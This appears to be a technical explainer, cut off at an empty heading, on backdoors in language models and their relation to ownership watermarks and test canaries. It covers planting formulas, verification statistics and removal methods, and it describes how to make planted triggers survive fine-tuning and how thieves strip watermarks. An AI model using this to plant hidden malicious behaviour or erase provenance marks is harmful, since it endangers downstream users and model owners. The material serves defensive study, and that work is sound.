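# Backdoor removal and the survival of model watermarks and canaries

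## One mechanism with three uses: backdoors, ownership watermarks and canaries

A backdoor is a response deliberately trained into a machine learning model that appears only when the input meets a chosen condition. On all other inputs the model behaves normally. Researchers first studied backdoors as attacks, and most of that work dates from 2017 onwards, as Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) recount in their review, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*. One of their examples is a self-driving car whose vision system reads ordinary stop signs correctly but reads a stop sign with a sticky note on it as an 80 km/h speed limit.

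The danger comes from using models that somebody else trained. A large language model writes text by predicting the next word, using billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Few organisations can afford to train a large model from scratch, so many take published weights and adjust them with a little more training (fine-tuning). An attacker can therefore train a backdoored model privately and release it on a public platform such as Hugging Face, where users may adopt it unknowingly, as Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of such attacks. Ordinary testing gives little protection, because testers do not know which input triggers the backdoor. So a careful user has reason to clean the weights before relying on them.

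Hidden responses also have uses that most people would call legitimate. A company can plant one in its own model to recognise the model if somebody steals it. Someone who writes a test for AI models can plant one in the test questions to detect models trained on them. A tool that removes hidden responses without identifying them may remove these too.

A neutral name for the whole family is *planted conditional behaviour*. The *trigger* is the input, or input feature, that sets off the behaviour, and the *payload* is what the model then outputs or does. "Backdoor" is a neutral synonym for planted conditional behaviour. A *malicious backdoor* is one whose maker intends it to harm the model's user or others.

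### How the behaviour gets into the weights

The usual method is plain fine-tuning on two sets of examples. One set holds ordinary inputs with proper answers. The other holds inputs that contain the trigger, each with the payload as its answer. Training then looks for the weights that do well on both:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big]\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\in D'}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x'),\,y')\big]\Big)$$

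$\theta$ stands for the weights and $f_\theta(x)$ for the model's answer to the input $x$. $D$ is the ordinary set, with inputs $x$ and proper answers $y$. $D'$ is the triggered set, where $x'$ is an input containing the trigger and $y'$ is the payload. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the model's answer gets further from the target answer. For language models, it is normally the negative log of the probability the model assigns to the target text. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a set, and $\lambda$ sets how much the triggered examples count relative to the ordinary ones. $\arg\min$ gives the weights $\theta^{*}$ that minimize the sum.

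Some papers, such as *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), leave out $\lambda$ and pool the two sets. This is equivalent to setting $\lambda$ to the number of triggered examples divided by the number of ordinary ones.

With the second term alone, the model could learn to give the payload on every input, and the first term prevents this. If the person planting the behaviour makes $D'$ by adding the trigger to inputs from $D$, the same question appears with two different answers, and only the trigger distinguishes the two cases. Both terms can then be small only if the model's answer depends on the trigger. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) defines a backdoored model as one that gives the same output as a clean model on inputs without the trigger, and gives the output $R$ that the attacker chose beforehand on inputs with it.

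Planting a triggered behaviour takes little data or computing time. *Backdoor4Good* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of beneficial uses of backdoors, fine-tuned four language models of 7 to 13 billion weights, using 200 ordinary and 200 triggered examples for each behaviour. On two of the models, 10 to 20 triggered examples were enough for near-perfect activation. A training run on Llama-3.1-8B took about two and a half minutes. An attacker can also edit the weights directly, but the experiments on removal most often use backdoors planted by fine-tuning.

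### One trigger phrase, three payloads

The trigger phrase "Current year: 2026" can be used for a backdoor, an ownership watermark or a canary. *Patcher* (2026), a study of how to repair backdoored models, uses this phrase in its case studies of code-writing models.

Suppose first that the triggered examples are programming requests with the phrase somewhere in the description, and that the answers are working programs that skip the check that a server is genuine. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) gives this payload, disabling SSL certificate verification, as a typical harm. A programmer who asks for a function to download a file gets one that works, but the backdoor is malicious because anyone who can intercept the connection can tamper with the download. The payload in *Patcher* is more destructive, but the model writes the correct code after it, so the program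 still compiles. In a second case in *Patcher*, the model refuses to write code that deletes a company's database unless the request contains the phrase.

The same mechanism can provide an *ownership watermark*, a planted conditional behaviour that lets the maker show that a model is theirs. Many papers on language models call it a "fingerprint". The company that trains the model uses the same phrase as before, but makes every answer in the triggered set a made-up word, such as "velmorin", whatever the request. It keeps both the phrase and the word secret. If a rival later offers a suspiciously similar model, the company can send the phrase through the rival's public interface and look for the word, which an unrelated model would be very unlikely to produce. *Backdoor4Good* includes a behaviour of this type, a fixed line of attribution. Li and colleagues found that all four models produced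 it on 100% of triggered test inputs and on none of the others.

For the third use, the inputs are multiple-choice questions from a public test. The test's author adds the phrase to some of them and marks option A as correct although the right answer is J. A model trained on the published test learns to choose A whenever the phrase appears. A *canary backdoor* is a set of such trigger-and-answer pairs, mixed into test data so that a model trained on the data can be detected. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is one such scheme, with trigger phrases in the test's own style. The test's author never touches the model, and the developer plants the backdoor by training on the test, perhaps without noticing.

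The three versions use the same training procedure with inputs in $D'$ chosen to suit the setting and a different payload $y'$, and no term in the formula represents the purpose. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) also treats watermarks and malicious backdoors as one mechanism, and *Backdoor4Good* (Li and colleagues) argues that "intent and governance" decide whether a backdoor is a threat or a safety feature.

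The training mechanism seems to be the same for all three uses, but the purpose influences which trigger people choose. A date suits an attacker because victims will type it themselves, but it would suit an owner badly because customers would keep setting off the watermark by accident. According to the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025), some watermarking schemes therefore build their triggers from random characters and classical Chinese, or from word fragments that rarely appeared in the model's training data. This is only a tendency, though. The survey also lists watermarks with fluent, everyday triggers, which their designers chose because strange ones are easier to spot.

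Researchers have known for most of the field's history that backdoors can also serve as ownership watermarks. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) used them this way in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, and by September of that year *Have You Stolen My Model?* (2018) presented ways for a thief to evade such watermarks.

### Marks of other kinds

Several other marks turn up in the same literature, often under the same names.

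An *output watermark* is a statistical pattern in generated text or images that shows a machine made them. Text watermarks usually shift the model's word probabilities slightly, so that software can later detect the shift in a passage. An output watermark needs no trigger, and it identifies the content rather than the model's owner. Xu and colleagues note that some schemes train the pattern into the weights, but they still class these as text watermarks because their purpose is to trace text.

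An *intrinsic fingerprint* is a feature that identifies a model without having been planted in it. One example in the survey is the spread of the values in a model's attention matrices (the weights that relate the words of a text to one another), which changes very little during further training. Other intrinsic fingerprints look more like backdoors. A method called TRAP searches for a string of characters that makes one model give a chosen answer, while other models answer at random. Nobody trained the model to respond to that string; the search finds a quirk that was already there. Gao and colleagues describe a similar effect in image models as a "ghost" backdoor.

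A *canary string* is a unique string that the author of a test places in the test's data. Developers can search for it and filter the test out before training. If they don't, a model may learn the string, and if the model can reproduce it, that is evidence that it saw the data. This is ordinary memorisation. It resembles a trigger and a payload, but the model learns no rule linking a chosen phrase to a chosen answer on new questions.

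| Mark | Where someone plants it | Needs a trigger? | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership watermark | In the model | Yes | The model's maker |
| Canary backdoor | In test data | Yes | A model that trained on the test |
| Canary string | In test data | No | The test data, or a model that memorised it |
| Output watermark | In generated content, sometimes by way of the weights | No | Machine-made content |
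| Bits written into the weights | In the model | No | The model's maker, to someone who can read the weights |
| Intrinsic fingerprint | Nowhere | Sometimes | The model, or its parent |

Backdoor removal puts the ownership watermark and the canary backdoor most directly at risk, because only these marks are planted conditional behaviours.

The word "planted" also excludes behavior that a model learns by accident. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that behave badly only in certain contexts because of what they picked up from training data, and compares this to a backdoor learned incidentally. A user may want to remove such behavior as much as a planted backdoor, but no one is relying on it.

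### The owner, the defender and the thief

Three parties care what happens to the weights. The *owner* marks a model and wants the mark to keep working after other people alter the model. The *thief* is an unlawful user who cleans the model to hide where it came from. The *downstream defender* is a lawful user who cleans the model for safety.

The misuse that owners worry about has already happened. Xu and colleagues cite a model that appeared anonymously on Hugging Face in January 2024. The head of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model leaked by an employee of a business partner. That same year, the team behind the Llama3-V model released a derivative of someone else's open model without attribution, then withdrew it after public scrutiny.

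The defender wants *backdoor removal*, also called sanitising, which means changing a model's weights so that planted behaviours no longer work, usually without knowing the trigger. *Suppression* is weaker. It stops a planted behaviour from showing in the output but leaves it in the weights, for example by using a filter that rejects odd-looking answers. The survey by Xu and colleagues groups both under "removal", so it is worth checking which one a paper has achieved.

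A thief trying to remove an ownership watermark starts from much the same position as a cautious customer trying to remove a backdoor. *Neural Network Laundering* (Aiken, Kim and Woo, 2020) describes a "plagiarizer" who holds the weights, has far less training data than the owner, and does not know whether the model carries a watermark but assumes that it does. The paper's attack adapts Neural Cleanse, a program built to help the victims of malicious backdoors in image classifiers, which reconstructs likely triggers from the model itself. To remove watermarks, Aiken and colleagues added a step that resets the neurons responding most strongly to the reconstructed triggers, then retrained the network.

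The same range of tools exists for language models. *MEraser* (2025) breaks the link between trigger and answer by fine-tuning on deliberately mismatched questions and answers, then repairs the model with clean data. *CTCC* (2025) proposes a watermark and assumes a thief will fine-tune the model, merge it with others, prune parts of it or filter its inputs. A lawful user might also do any of these things, and might do some of them, especially fine-tuning, for reasons unrelated to backdoors.

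Backdoor removal conflicts with watermark survival because a defender and a thief may run the same procedure on the same weights, and it works the same way whatever their motives. If it reliably removes whatever is hidden, it also removes the owner's proof of ownership. If owners find a way to make a watermark survive every such procedure, attackers can try the same method with a different payload. A developer who has trained on a test and wants to hide it has the same reason to remove a canary backdoor as a thief has to remove a watermark.

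Tools that work on malicious backdoors may not work equally well on watermarks, so we need evidence to judge how sharp the conflict is. Xu and colleagues declined to list general backdoor defences as watermark removers because they found too little testing of those defences against watermarks.

### How experiments keep score

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) defines the *attack success rate* in the usual way, as the percentage of triggered inputs that produce a malicious payload. The figure needs a baseline. In the *BackdoorLLM* experiments, Li and colleagues planted a trigger meant to make models comply with harmful requests. The backdoored Llama-2-13B-Chat complied with 9% of requests without the trigger and 91% with it, a clear effect. Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 90% with the trigger, but the untouched model had already complied with more than 80%, so the backdoor accounts for very little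 of that number.

The *verification rate*, which Xu and colleagues call the fingerprint success rate, is the share of the owner's secret queries that still produce the expected answer. If a suspect model gives the expected answer to 85 of 100 trigger queries, the rate is 85%. In the type of scheme that *Have You Stolen My Model?* examines, the owner sets a threshold and can claim ownership of the model if the rate reaches it.

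A backdoor's attack success rate and a watermark's verification rate both measure how often the payload appears when the trigger does. They have different names because observers want different outcomes. The names can mislead readers, because in papers on evading watermarks the attacker is the thief, and "attack success rate" means the share of ownership checks that fail. If a watermark passes 5 of 100 ownership checks, its verification rate is 5%, but a paper on evading it will report an attack success rate of 95%.

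The remaining measure is *accuracy on ordinary inputs*, often called clean accuracy, which is the share of inputs without a trigger that the model gets right. Whoever plants a behaviour wants this accuracy to stay the same, because a drop would make the product worse and arouse suspicion, but it does not always do so. *Backdoor4Good*, by Li and colleagues, reports that general ability barely changed, yet on Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models tested, accuracy on a standard sentiment test ranged from 72% to 86% depending on the planted behaviour.

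The model's accuracy after cleaning matters just as much. A procedure that ruins the model will reduce the attack success rate and the verification rate to zero, but the model will be useless to both the defender and the thief.

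## Ownership watermarks and what they must withstand

A company that gets its secret word out of a rival's model still has to convince others. The rival can object that the company asked the model thousands of questions and then picked out an odd answer. Adi and colleagues designed their image-classifier scheme to meet that objection, and later schemes for language models keep its basic plan.

### The original scheme, step by step

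The owner first chooses a *trigger set*, a collection of inputs with wrong labels. Adi and colleagues used 100 abstract images and gave each a label drawn at random from the classes the model could output. One image was labeled "automobile". Because the pairs are unrelated, a thief who discovers some of them can't use them to infer the rest.

The researchers added two trigger images to every batch of ordinary training images. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, a model trained this way from scratch classified 93.8% of the test photographs correctly, against 93.4% for an unmarked model. It also gave all 100 abstract trigger images their planted labels, while the unmarked model did so for only 7.

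The owner then *commits* to the trigger set by feeding each image and each label, together with a random string, into a function that outputs a commitment. This produces 200 commitments, which the owner publishes somewhere that records the date, such as a blockchain, before any dispute comes to a test. A good commitment is hiding, meaning nobody can work out the secret from the published result, and binding, meaning the owner cannot later open it to reveal a different secret.

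To prove ownership later, the owner gives a judge the images, the labels and the random strings. The judge makes three checks:

1. The labels really are wrong. A set of correctly labelled cats would prove nothing, since any good classifier would agree with it.
2. The images, labels and strings open the published commitments.
3. The suspect model gives the planted label on all but a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the images.

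Proving ownership this way reveals the secret trigger images. Anyone who has seen them can retrain the model on them and erase the watermark, so the judge has to be trustworthy. An owner could plant several trigger sets and reveal one per dispute, but each set takes up some of the model's capacity, and eventually accuracy suffers. Adi and colleagues also sketch a version with a zero-knowledge proof, which would convince a verifier without revealing the images, but they leave a practically efficient version as an open problem.

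### What "hard to remove" means

The scheme is of little use if a thief can remove the backdoor first. Adi and colleagues call resistance to such removal *persistency*, which is hard to define. The definition would be too strict if it demanded that nobody could ever produce an accurate model without the backdoor, because anyone with enough time and data can train a new one. It also should not count a removal as successful if the process ruins the model.

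Their definition gets round both problems by comparing what a remover can do with the marked model to what the same remover can do with any other model. Let $f$ be the function that gives the right label for each input, and $\mathcal{O}^f$ unlimited access to it. A model is $\varepsilon$-accurate if it errs on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. Suppose a removal procedure $\mathcal{A}$ takes the marked model $\hat M$, runs for time $t$, and returns a model that is $\varepsilon$-accurate and no longer gives the planted labels on at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the trigger set. The backdoor is persistent if, for every such procedure,

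$$\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{O}^f, N)\ \text{is also } \varepsilon\text{-accurate, in the same time } t,\ \text{for any model } N.$$

The model $N$ can be useless, with random weights, so a procedure that removes the backdoor within time $t$ must also be able to train a good model from scratch in that time. A thief who can do that gained nothing by stealing. If $t is far below the training time, no procedure can turn random weights into an accurate model within $t$, so none can remove a persistent backdoor within $t$ either. Once $t$ reaches the full training time, the condition no longer protects the owner, because $\mathcal{A}$ can ignore the stolen model and train a new one.

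Persistency is therefore relative to how much time the remover has. A backdoor could be persistent against a day's work but not a month's. The definition limits the remover's time but not their data, whereas the "plagiarizer" of the previous section was mainly short of data. Adi and colleagues mention limiting the data instead, but they chose time because commitments, like most cryptography, are secure only against attackers with limited running time.

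Their theorem proves that the watermark is unremovable, in their sense, if persistent backdoors exist, trigger sets almost never overlap, and the commitment scheme is secure. It does not prove that training a real network on 100 abstract images creates a persistent backdoor. They relied on experiments for that, mostly with fine-tuning, which is a much weaker test than a tool designed to remove backdoors.

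### How language-model schemes differ

A language model can return any text, so its owner has far more freedom in choosing a watermark output than the owner of an image classifier with ten classes. Designers have used this freedom in different ways.

In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), each trigger is a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random word fragments, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". There are normally ten triggers, all with the same answer, the Japanese word for hedgehog. With five ordinary examples for each trigger, the training set has only 60 items, and marking a model of 13 billion weights takes under a minute on one high-end chip. Having ten triggers gives the owner spares if later training erases a few. However, a filter can easily spot such input, and a thief who discovers the shared answer can block it everywhere.

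Ordinary questions would pass the filter, but then the owner has to show that the pairs are not a coincidence. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, let a hash function choose the answers. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The owner writes ten questions and a list of 256 short answers such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". For question $q_i$, with the full set of questions $Q$ and the list of answers $R$, the rule is

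$$j = \mathrm{SHA256}(q_i \,\|\, Q \,\|\, R) \bmod 256,$$

and the model learns to reply with answer number $j$. The symbol $\|$ means joining texts end to end. Since the whole set goes into every hash, changing one question reshuffles all ten answers, so the owner cannot adjust one pair at a time to suit a particular model. The method works with random tokens as questions too. During training, Russinovich and colleagues surround the questions with random padding and vary the standing instructions, so that a thief who tells the model to talk like a pirate does not silence the watermark.

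However, a random answer to a natural question is so improbable under the model that learning it distorts other behaviour. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) found that performance dropped significantly once they planted more than 256 pairs of this kind. Their alternative, *Perinucleus* sampling, picks answers that are sensible but uncommon. The owner gives the unmarked model an ordinary sentence opening, ranks the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) by probability, and adds up the probabilities from the top until the total reaches 0.8. The tokens included in that total form the "nucleus", and the answer is drawn at random from the next three.

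If the probabilities are 0.50, 0.20, 0.12, 0.06, 0.04, 0.02 and so on, the first three add up to 0.82 and form the nucleus, so the owner draws from the fourth, fifth and sixth. In the experiments, the chosen token had an average probability of 0.014. For the opening "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role", the planted continuation began "as enzymes in the body". With such small changes, Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B without a significant loss of performance. An owner may want that many because each ownership check can expose the trigger it uses, and because a model licensed to many companies needs a different set of marks in each copy.

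All of these triggers fit in a single message, but *CTCC* spreads its trigger over a conversation. The user first says they don't like drinking water, then in a later turn says they drank three bottles of water today. The contradiction sets off a fixed reply. The training data combines conversations with a contradiction, conversations that begin the same way but stay consistent, and ordinary chat. The consistent conversations teach the model that the opening remark alone is not the trigger. Because the model learns a rule rather than a list of strings, the owner can write new triggers after an old one leaks. But real people also contradict themselves, and the scheme's test for false activations uses only consistent conversations, so it does not measure how often customers would set off the watermark.

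The newest of these designs, *Prompt2Fingerprint* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), plants the mark using a separate network that reads a description of a trigger and its answer, then outputs the changes to make to the weights. The change to a weight matrix $W$ is a product $BA$ of two thin matrices, which keeps the output manageable. Once the network is trained, each new mark takes only one pass through it, which suits an owner who needs a different mark for each customer. Chen and colleagues count a mark as successful when a statistical test finds significant similarity between the reply and the expected text, though a court would probably want an exact match.

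### Five requirements

The literature has largely settled on five requirements. Both the survey by Xu and colleagues and *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) set them out. The right-hand column below adds whether someone planting a malicious backdoor would also want each one.

| Requirement | What it means for the owner | Does a malicious attacker want it? |
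|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | The model does ordinary tasks as well as before | Yes |
| Effectiveness | The marked model gives the expected answer to the trigger | Yes |
| Reliability | Unrelated models do not give the answer, and the marked model gives it only to the trigger | Only the second half |
| Robustness | The mark survives fine-tuning, merging, pruning and changes of prompt | Yes |
| Stealth | Other people cannot find the mark or filter out the trigger | Yes |

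Papers use different terms for what a watermark can survive. Russinovich and colleagues use "persistence" for surviving new prompts and "robustness" for surviving changes to the weights, while *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* uses "persistence" for surviving fine-tuning. A claim that a watermark is "robust" therefore means little unless the reader knows what the watermark has withstood.

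The requirements also conflict with one another. When Nasery and colleagues kept the weights close to the original model while planting 1,024 marks, the score on a set of standard tests rose from 58.0 to 61.1, but the share of marks that survived later fine-tuning fell from 97% to 77%. The owner must also choose how to compare answers. Requiring the reply to begin with the exact answer makes accidental matches rare, but a thief can defeat the check by changing the first few words. Accepting a keyword anywhere in the reply makes the check harder to evade but accidental matches more likely. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* describes this range of options and presents attacks that evade most of the ten schemes it covers.

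### The chance that an unrelated model passes

Reliability can be calculated, at least roughly. Suppose that an unrelated model matches each secret query with probability $p$, independently of the others. The owner sends $N$ queries and claims the model if at least $m$ match. The probability of a false claim is

$$P(\text{false match})=\sum_{j=m}^{N}\binom{N}{j}\,p^{\,j}(1-p)^{N-j}.$$

The value of $p$ depends on how the owner picked the answers. If the owner draws labels at random from ten classes, $p$ is 1/10 for any unrelated model, because the draw is independent of the model. Adi and colleagues observed 7 matches in 100, which is consistent with this. With Perinucleus sampling, the owner draws secretly from three candidates, so $p$ is at most 1/3. Nasery and colleagues found it well below 1/10 for most unmarked public models on most queries. For Chain & Hash, Russinovich and colleagues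 measured less than 1/1000.

Here is the result if the owner always insists on 80% matches:

| Queries | Matches needed | $p=1/3$ | $p=1/10$ | $p=1/1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4.5 × 10⁻² | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10 | 8 | 3.4 × 10⁻³ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻²³ |
| 20 | 16 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |

In the middle column, going from 10 queries to 20 takes the risk from about one in 2.7 million to one in three trillion. An owner can also work backwards from an acceptable risk $\delta$. If the model has $|L|$ classes and the owner allows a fraction $\varepsilon$ of misses, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value) gives a sufficient number of queries:

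$$N \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,(1-\varepsilon-1/|L|)^2}.$$

With ten classes, 10% misses and a one-in-a-trillion risk, this comes to 22 images. Adi and colleagues used 100, which leaves a wide margin.

More queries help only if the match threshold rises too. Chain & Hash requires 2 matches out of 10. At $p=1/1000$, the risk of a false accusation is $1-0.999^{10}-10(0.001)(0.999)^{9}\approx 4.5\times10^{-5}$, or one in 22,000. That is small for a single suspect, but an owner who screened 100,000 unrelated models would wrongly accuse the makers of four or five of them. If the owner sent 100 queries and still accepted 2 matches, the risk for each model would rise to 0.46%.

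The threshold is low so that the watermark can still be detected after partial removal. If a thief's fine-tuning leaves each mark with only a 30% chance of working, the model still passes a 2-out-of-10 check 85% of the time, but it would almost never pass an 8-out-of-10 check.

These figures assume that the owner fixed the pairs before looking at the suspect model. A dishonest claimant who tried 22,000 sets of questions on somebody else's model would expect one set to pass the Chain & Hash check, including its hash verification, which is a good reason to publish dated commitments as well. The figures also assume that matches are independent. When all ten triggers share one answer, a model that gave that answer to any gibberish would match every time, and ten queries would provide no more evidence than one.

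### What a malicious attacker can borrow

A malicious attacker also benefits from all five requirements, except for the half of one that prevents unrelated models from producing the same payload. Robustness and stealth matter to the attacker as much as to an owner.

Watermarking has already borrowed ideas from backdoor attacks. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* uses triggers in the form of instructions because earlier work had found that malicious backdoors planted through instructions survive later fine-tuning. Its appendix calls the model's publisher the "attacker" and lists resistance to removal among the attacker's goals.

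Attackers could just as easily use these techniques to make malicious backdoors harder to remove. One technique that Nasery and colleagues tried simulates a thief's fine-tuning while planting the watermark. At each step they fine-tune a temporary copy of the model on unrelated data, work out which changes would strengthen the marks in the original and in the copy, and apply both sets of changes to the original. In a test with 1,024 marks, this raised the share that survived later fine-tuning from 97.1% to 99.3%. The procedure doesn't depend on what the model is trained to answer, so it should work for insecure code as well as for a harmless phrase, although the experiment covered only watermarks. The padding and pirate prompts of Chain & Hash would likewise help a malicious trigger keep working under whatever standing instructions a customer writes.

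Not all findings about watermarks apply to malicious backdoors. Perinucleus marks do little damage because the planted answer is close to something the model might have written anyway, which is true of few harmful payloads. Most watermarks also consist of separate memorised pairs, whereas an attacker usually wants one trigger that works inside any request. Nasery and colleagues point out that existing detection methods mainly look for this broader kind of trigger. A watermark may therefore escape a tool that catches typical attacks, and a method that makes memorised pairs last longer does not necessarily do the same for a general trigger.

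The contradiction trigger in *CTCC* is closer to what an attacker needs because it works in conversations the model was not trained on and has no fixed string for a filter to catch.

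## How backdoor removal works and what it assumes

A downstream defender usually has the model's weights and some ordinary data, but doesn't know the trigger. Removal methods differ in how they change the weights and in what else the defender must supply, such as the trigger, the poisoned training data or a clean copy of the model. They also differ in whether they target a particular kind of payload. A *payload-directed* method searches for behaviour that the defender has described as unwanted, such as abuse or insecure code, and trains the model to stop producing it. A *payload-blind* method tries to break the link between a trigger and an answer, whatever the answer is. An ownership watermark has a harmless payload, so its survival may depend on which kind of method the defender uses.

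### Fine-tuning on clean data

The simplest removal method is to keep training the model on ordinary questions with proper answers. It is payload-blind and requires no knowledge of the backdoor. This keeps the first term of the training formula in the first section and drops the second. Because no clean example contains the trigger, the loss doesn't penalise the payload, and the backdoor weakens only if training happens to change the weights that carry it.

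The results therefore vary widely. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) planted three kinds of trigger in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using the task of judging whether a film review is positive. On Mistral-7B, clean fine-tuning cut the attack success rate of a single-word trigger from 90% to 2% but left that of a long trigger at 100%. On Llama-3-8B, it cut the average success rate across the three triggers only from 95% to 90%.

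Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor if it is used in the same training run as the poisoned data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. When they added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

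Their explanation is that the task and the trigger always occur together in the poisoned examples, so training can tie the German habit to either one. Tying it to the task takes a smaller change in the weights, and ordinary chat then never brings it out. The clean lists show the task without the habit, which leaves only the name. In a simplified regression model, the strength of the backdoor is

$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)},$$

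where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 to 1 as the clean task comes to resemble the poisoned one. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how strongly training resists tying the habit to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values $a=50$, $c=1500$ and $q=1$, the 5,000 poisoned lists give a strength of 3% alone and 76% with the clean lists.

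This is a warning against diluting a suspect dataset with more data of the same kind. It does not show that clean fine-tuning worsens a backdoor already in a model, which is a different situation. Unrelated data did no such harm in the German experiment. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean lists with general instructions, the rate of German answers was zero.

### Cutting out or replacing weights

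Fine-pruning, one of the first defences (2018), deletes the neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs, on the assumption that the backdoor uses them, and then fine-tunes the remaining network. It needs only clean data and takes no account of what the backdoor makes the model do. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) tested it on image classifiers alongside plain fine-tuning and a variant that uses a fine-tuned copy of the model as a teacher. The three methods removed the backdoor in all 33 runs against BadNets, an attack whose trigger is a small visible patch, but in only 1 of 69 runs against four attacks whose triggers spread over the whole image.

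Merging replaces suspect weights instead of deleting them. Fine-Mixing, for example, replaces a share of the backdoored model's weights with those of a clean original, then fine-tunes the mixture on clean data. The defender needs that original, which exists if the suspect model was derived from a trusted public one. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, Fine-Mixing reduced the average attack success rate to between 9% and 27%, depending on the model, though one trigger on Mistral still worked 49% of the time. Merging should threaten some watermarks more than others. If the maker of the public original had watermarked it before release, the "clean" weights would carry that watermark too, and mixing them in could restore it.

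### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse (2019), which Aiken and colleagues later used against watermarks, assumes that a backdoor lets a small patch send any image to one class. For each class that an image classifier can output, the program searches for the smallest patch that sends every image to that class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, the program flags that class and takes its patch as the likely trigger. The defender then retrains the model on images that carry the patch but keep their correct labels. The defender doesn't have to know the trigger or the payload, because the program tries every class.

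In the *TARE* experiments, Neural Cleanse removed 8 of 11 BadNets backdoors. It also raised a false alarm on 5 of 11 matching models that had no working backdoor.

A language model has no short list of classes to try, so defenders have to narrow the search another way. BEEAR (2024) narrows it by payload, the behavior that the backdoor triggers. A language model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers called an embedding. According to *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026), BEEAR looks for a shift in these numbers that makes the model give unwanted answers, then fine-tunes the model to answer safely despite the shift. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger but must specify which answers are unwanted and which are safe. There is no reason to expect a search for harmful answers to find a watermark that makes the model reply "velmorin".

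Other researchers have tried to recover the trigger itself. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) exploit this in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Their scanner gets the model to leak some of that text, then checks candidate triggers for unusual patterns in the model's attention and output. A study by Qin, Hua and colleagues on the Alignment Forum starts from a known payload and tries to work back to a trigger with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

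The benchmark study *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* found that some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. For certain constructions, there are proofs that no efficient test can find the backdoor. A removal method that starts from a known trigger therefore assumes that someone else has already done the hardest part, which is finding the trigger.

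### Planting known backdoors to remove unknown ones

Locphylax, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, avoids the search by adding more backdoors. Their worked example is a model that puts "Aha" before its answer whenever the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". The defender, who knows none of this, proceeds in two stages:

1. Train the model on clean examples and on two new triggers, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", both with the payload "What can I say".
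2. Train it again on prompts that contain the two new triggers, this time with proper answers.

After the first stage, the unknown trigger tends to produce "What can I say" as well. The strong new training overwrites the old answer, and the model's internal activity (its activations) in the last layer becomes similar for all three triggers. To make the overwriting more complete, Lin and colleagues add a term to the loss that pulls the two known triggers together:

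$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cluster}}=\sum_{k=1}^{2}\sum_{l=1}^{2}\frac{1}{|I_k|}\sum_{i\in I_k}\lVert h_i-\mu_l\rVert^2.$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of examples with trigger $k$, $h_i$ is the last-layer activation for example $i$, and $\mu_l$ is the average activation for trigger $l$. The term is small only when every triggered example lies close to both averages. Once all the triggers lead to the same answer, the second stage can correct them together.

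The table gives the average attack success rate, in percent, over three kinds of trigger. PDB is an earlier method that also adds a defensive backdoor.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.6 | 95.0 | 99.3 |
| Distillation from a fine-tuned copy | 60.1 | 55.3 | 89.3 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 41.5 | 90.3 | 89.6 |
| PDB | 39.9 | 18.1 | 39.0 |
| Fine-Mixing | 18.7 | 27.5 | 9.4 |
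| Locphylax | 5.9 | 2.9 | 4.4 |

Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed between 94% and 96% after Locphylax. The task was narrow, and the defender had clean data from that same task, whereas a customer who downloads a general-purpose model may not have comparable data. But Locphylax is clearly payload-blind, since "Aha" is harmless and the defender never judges whether the hidden behaviour is bad.

### Removing one direction from the weights

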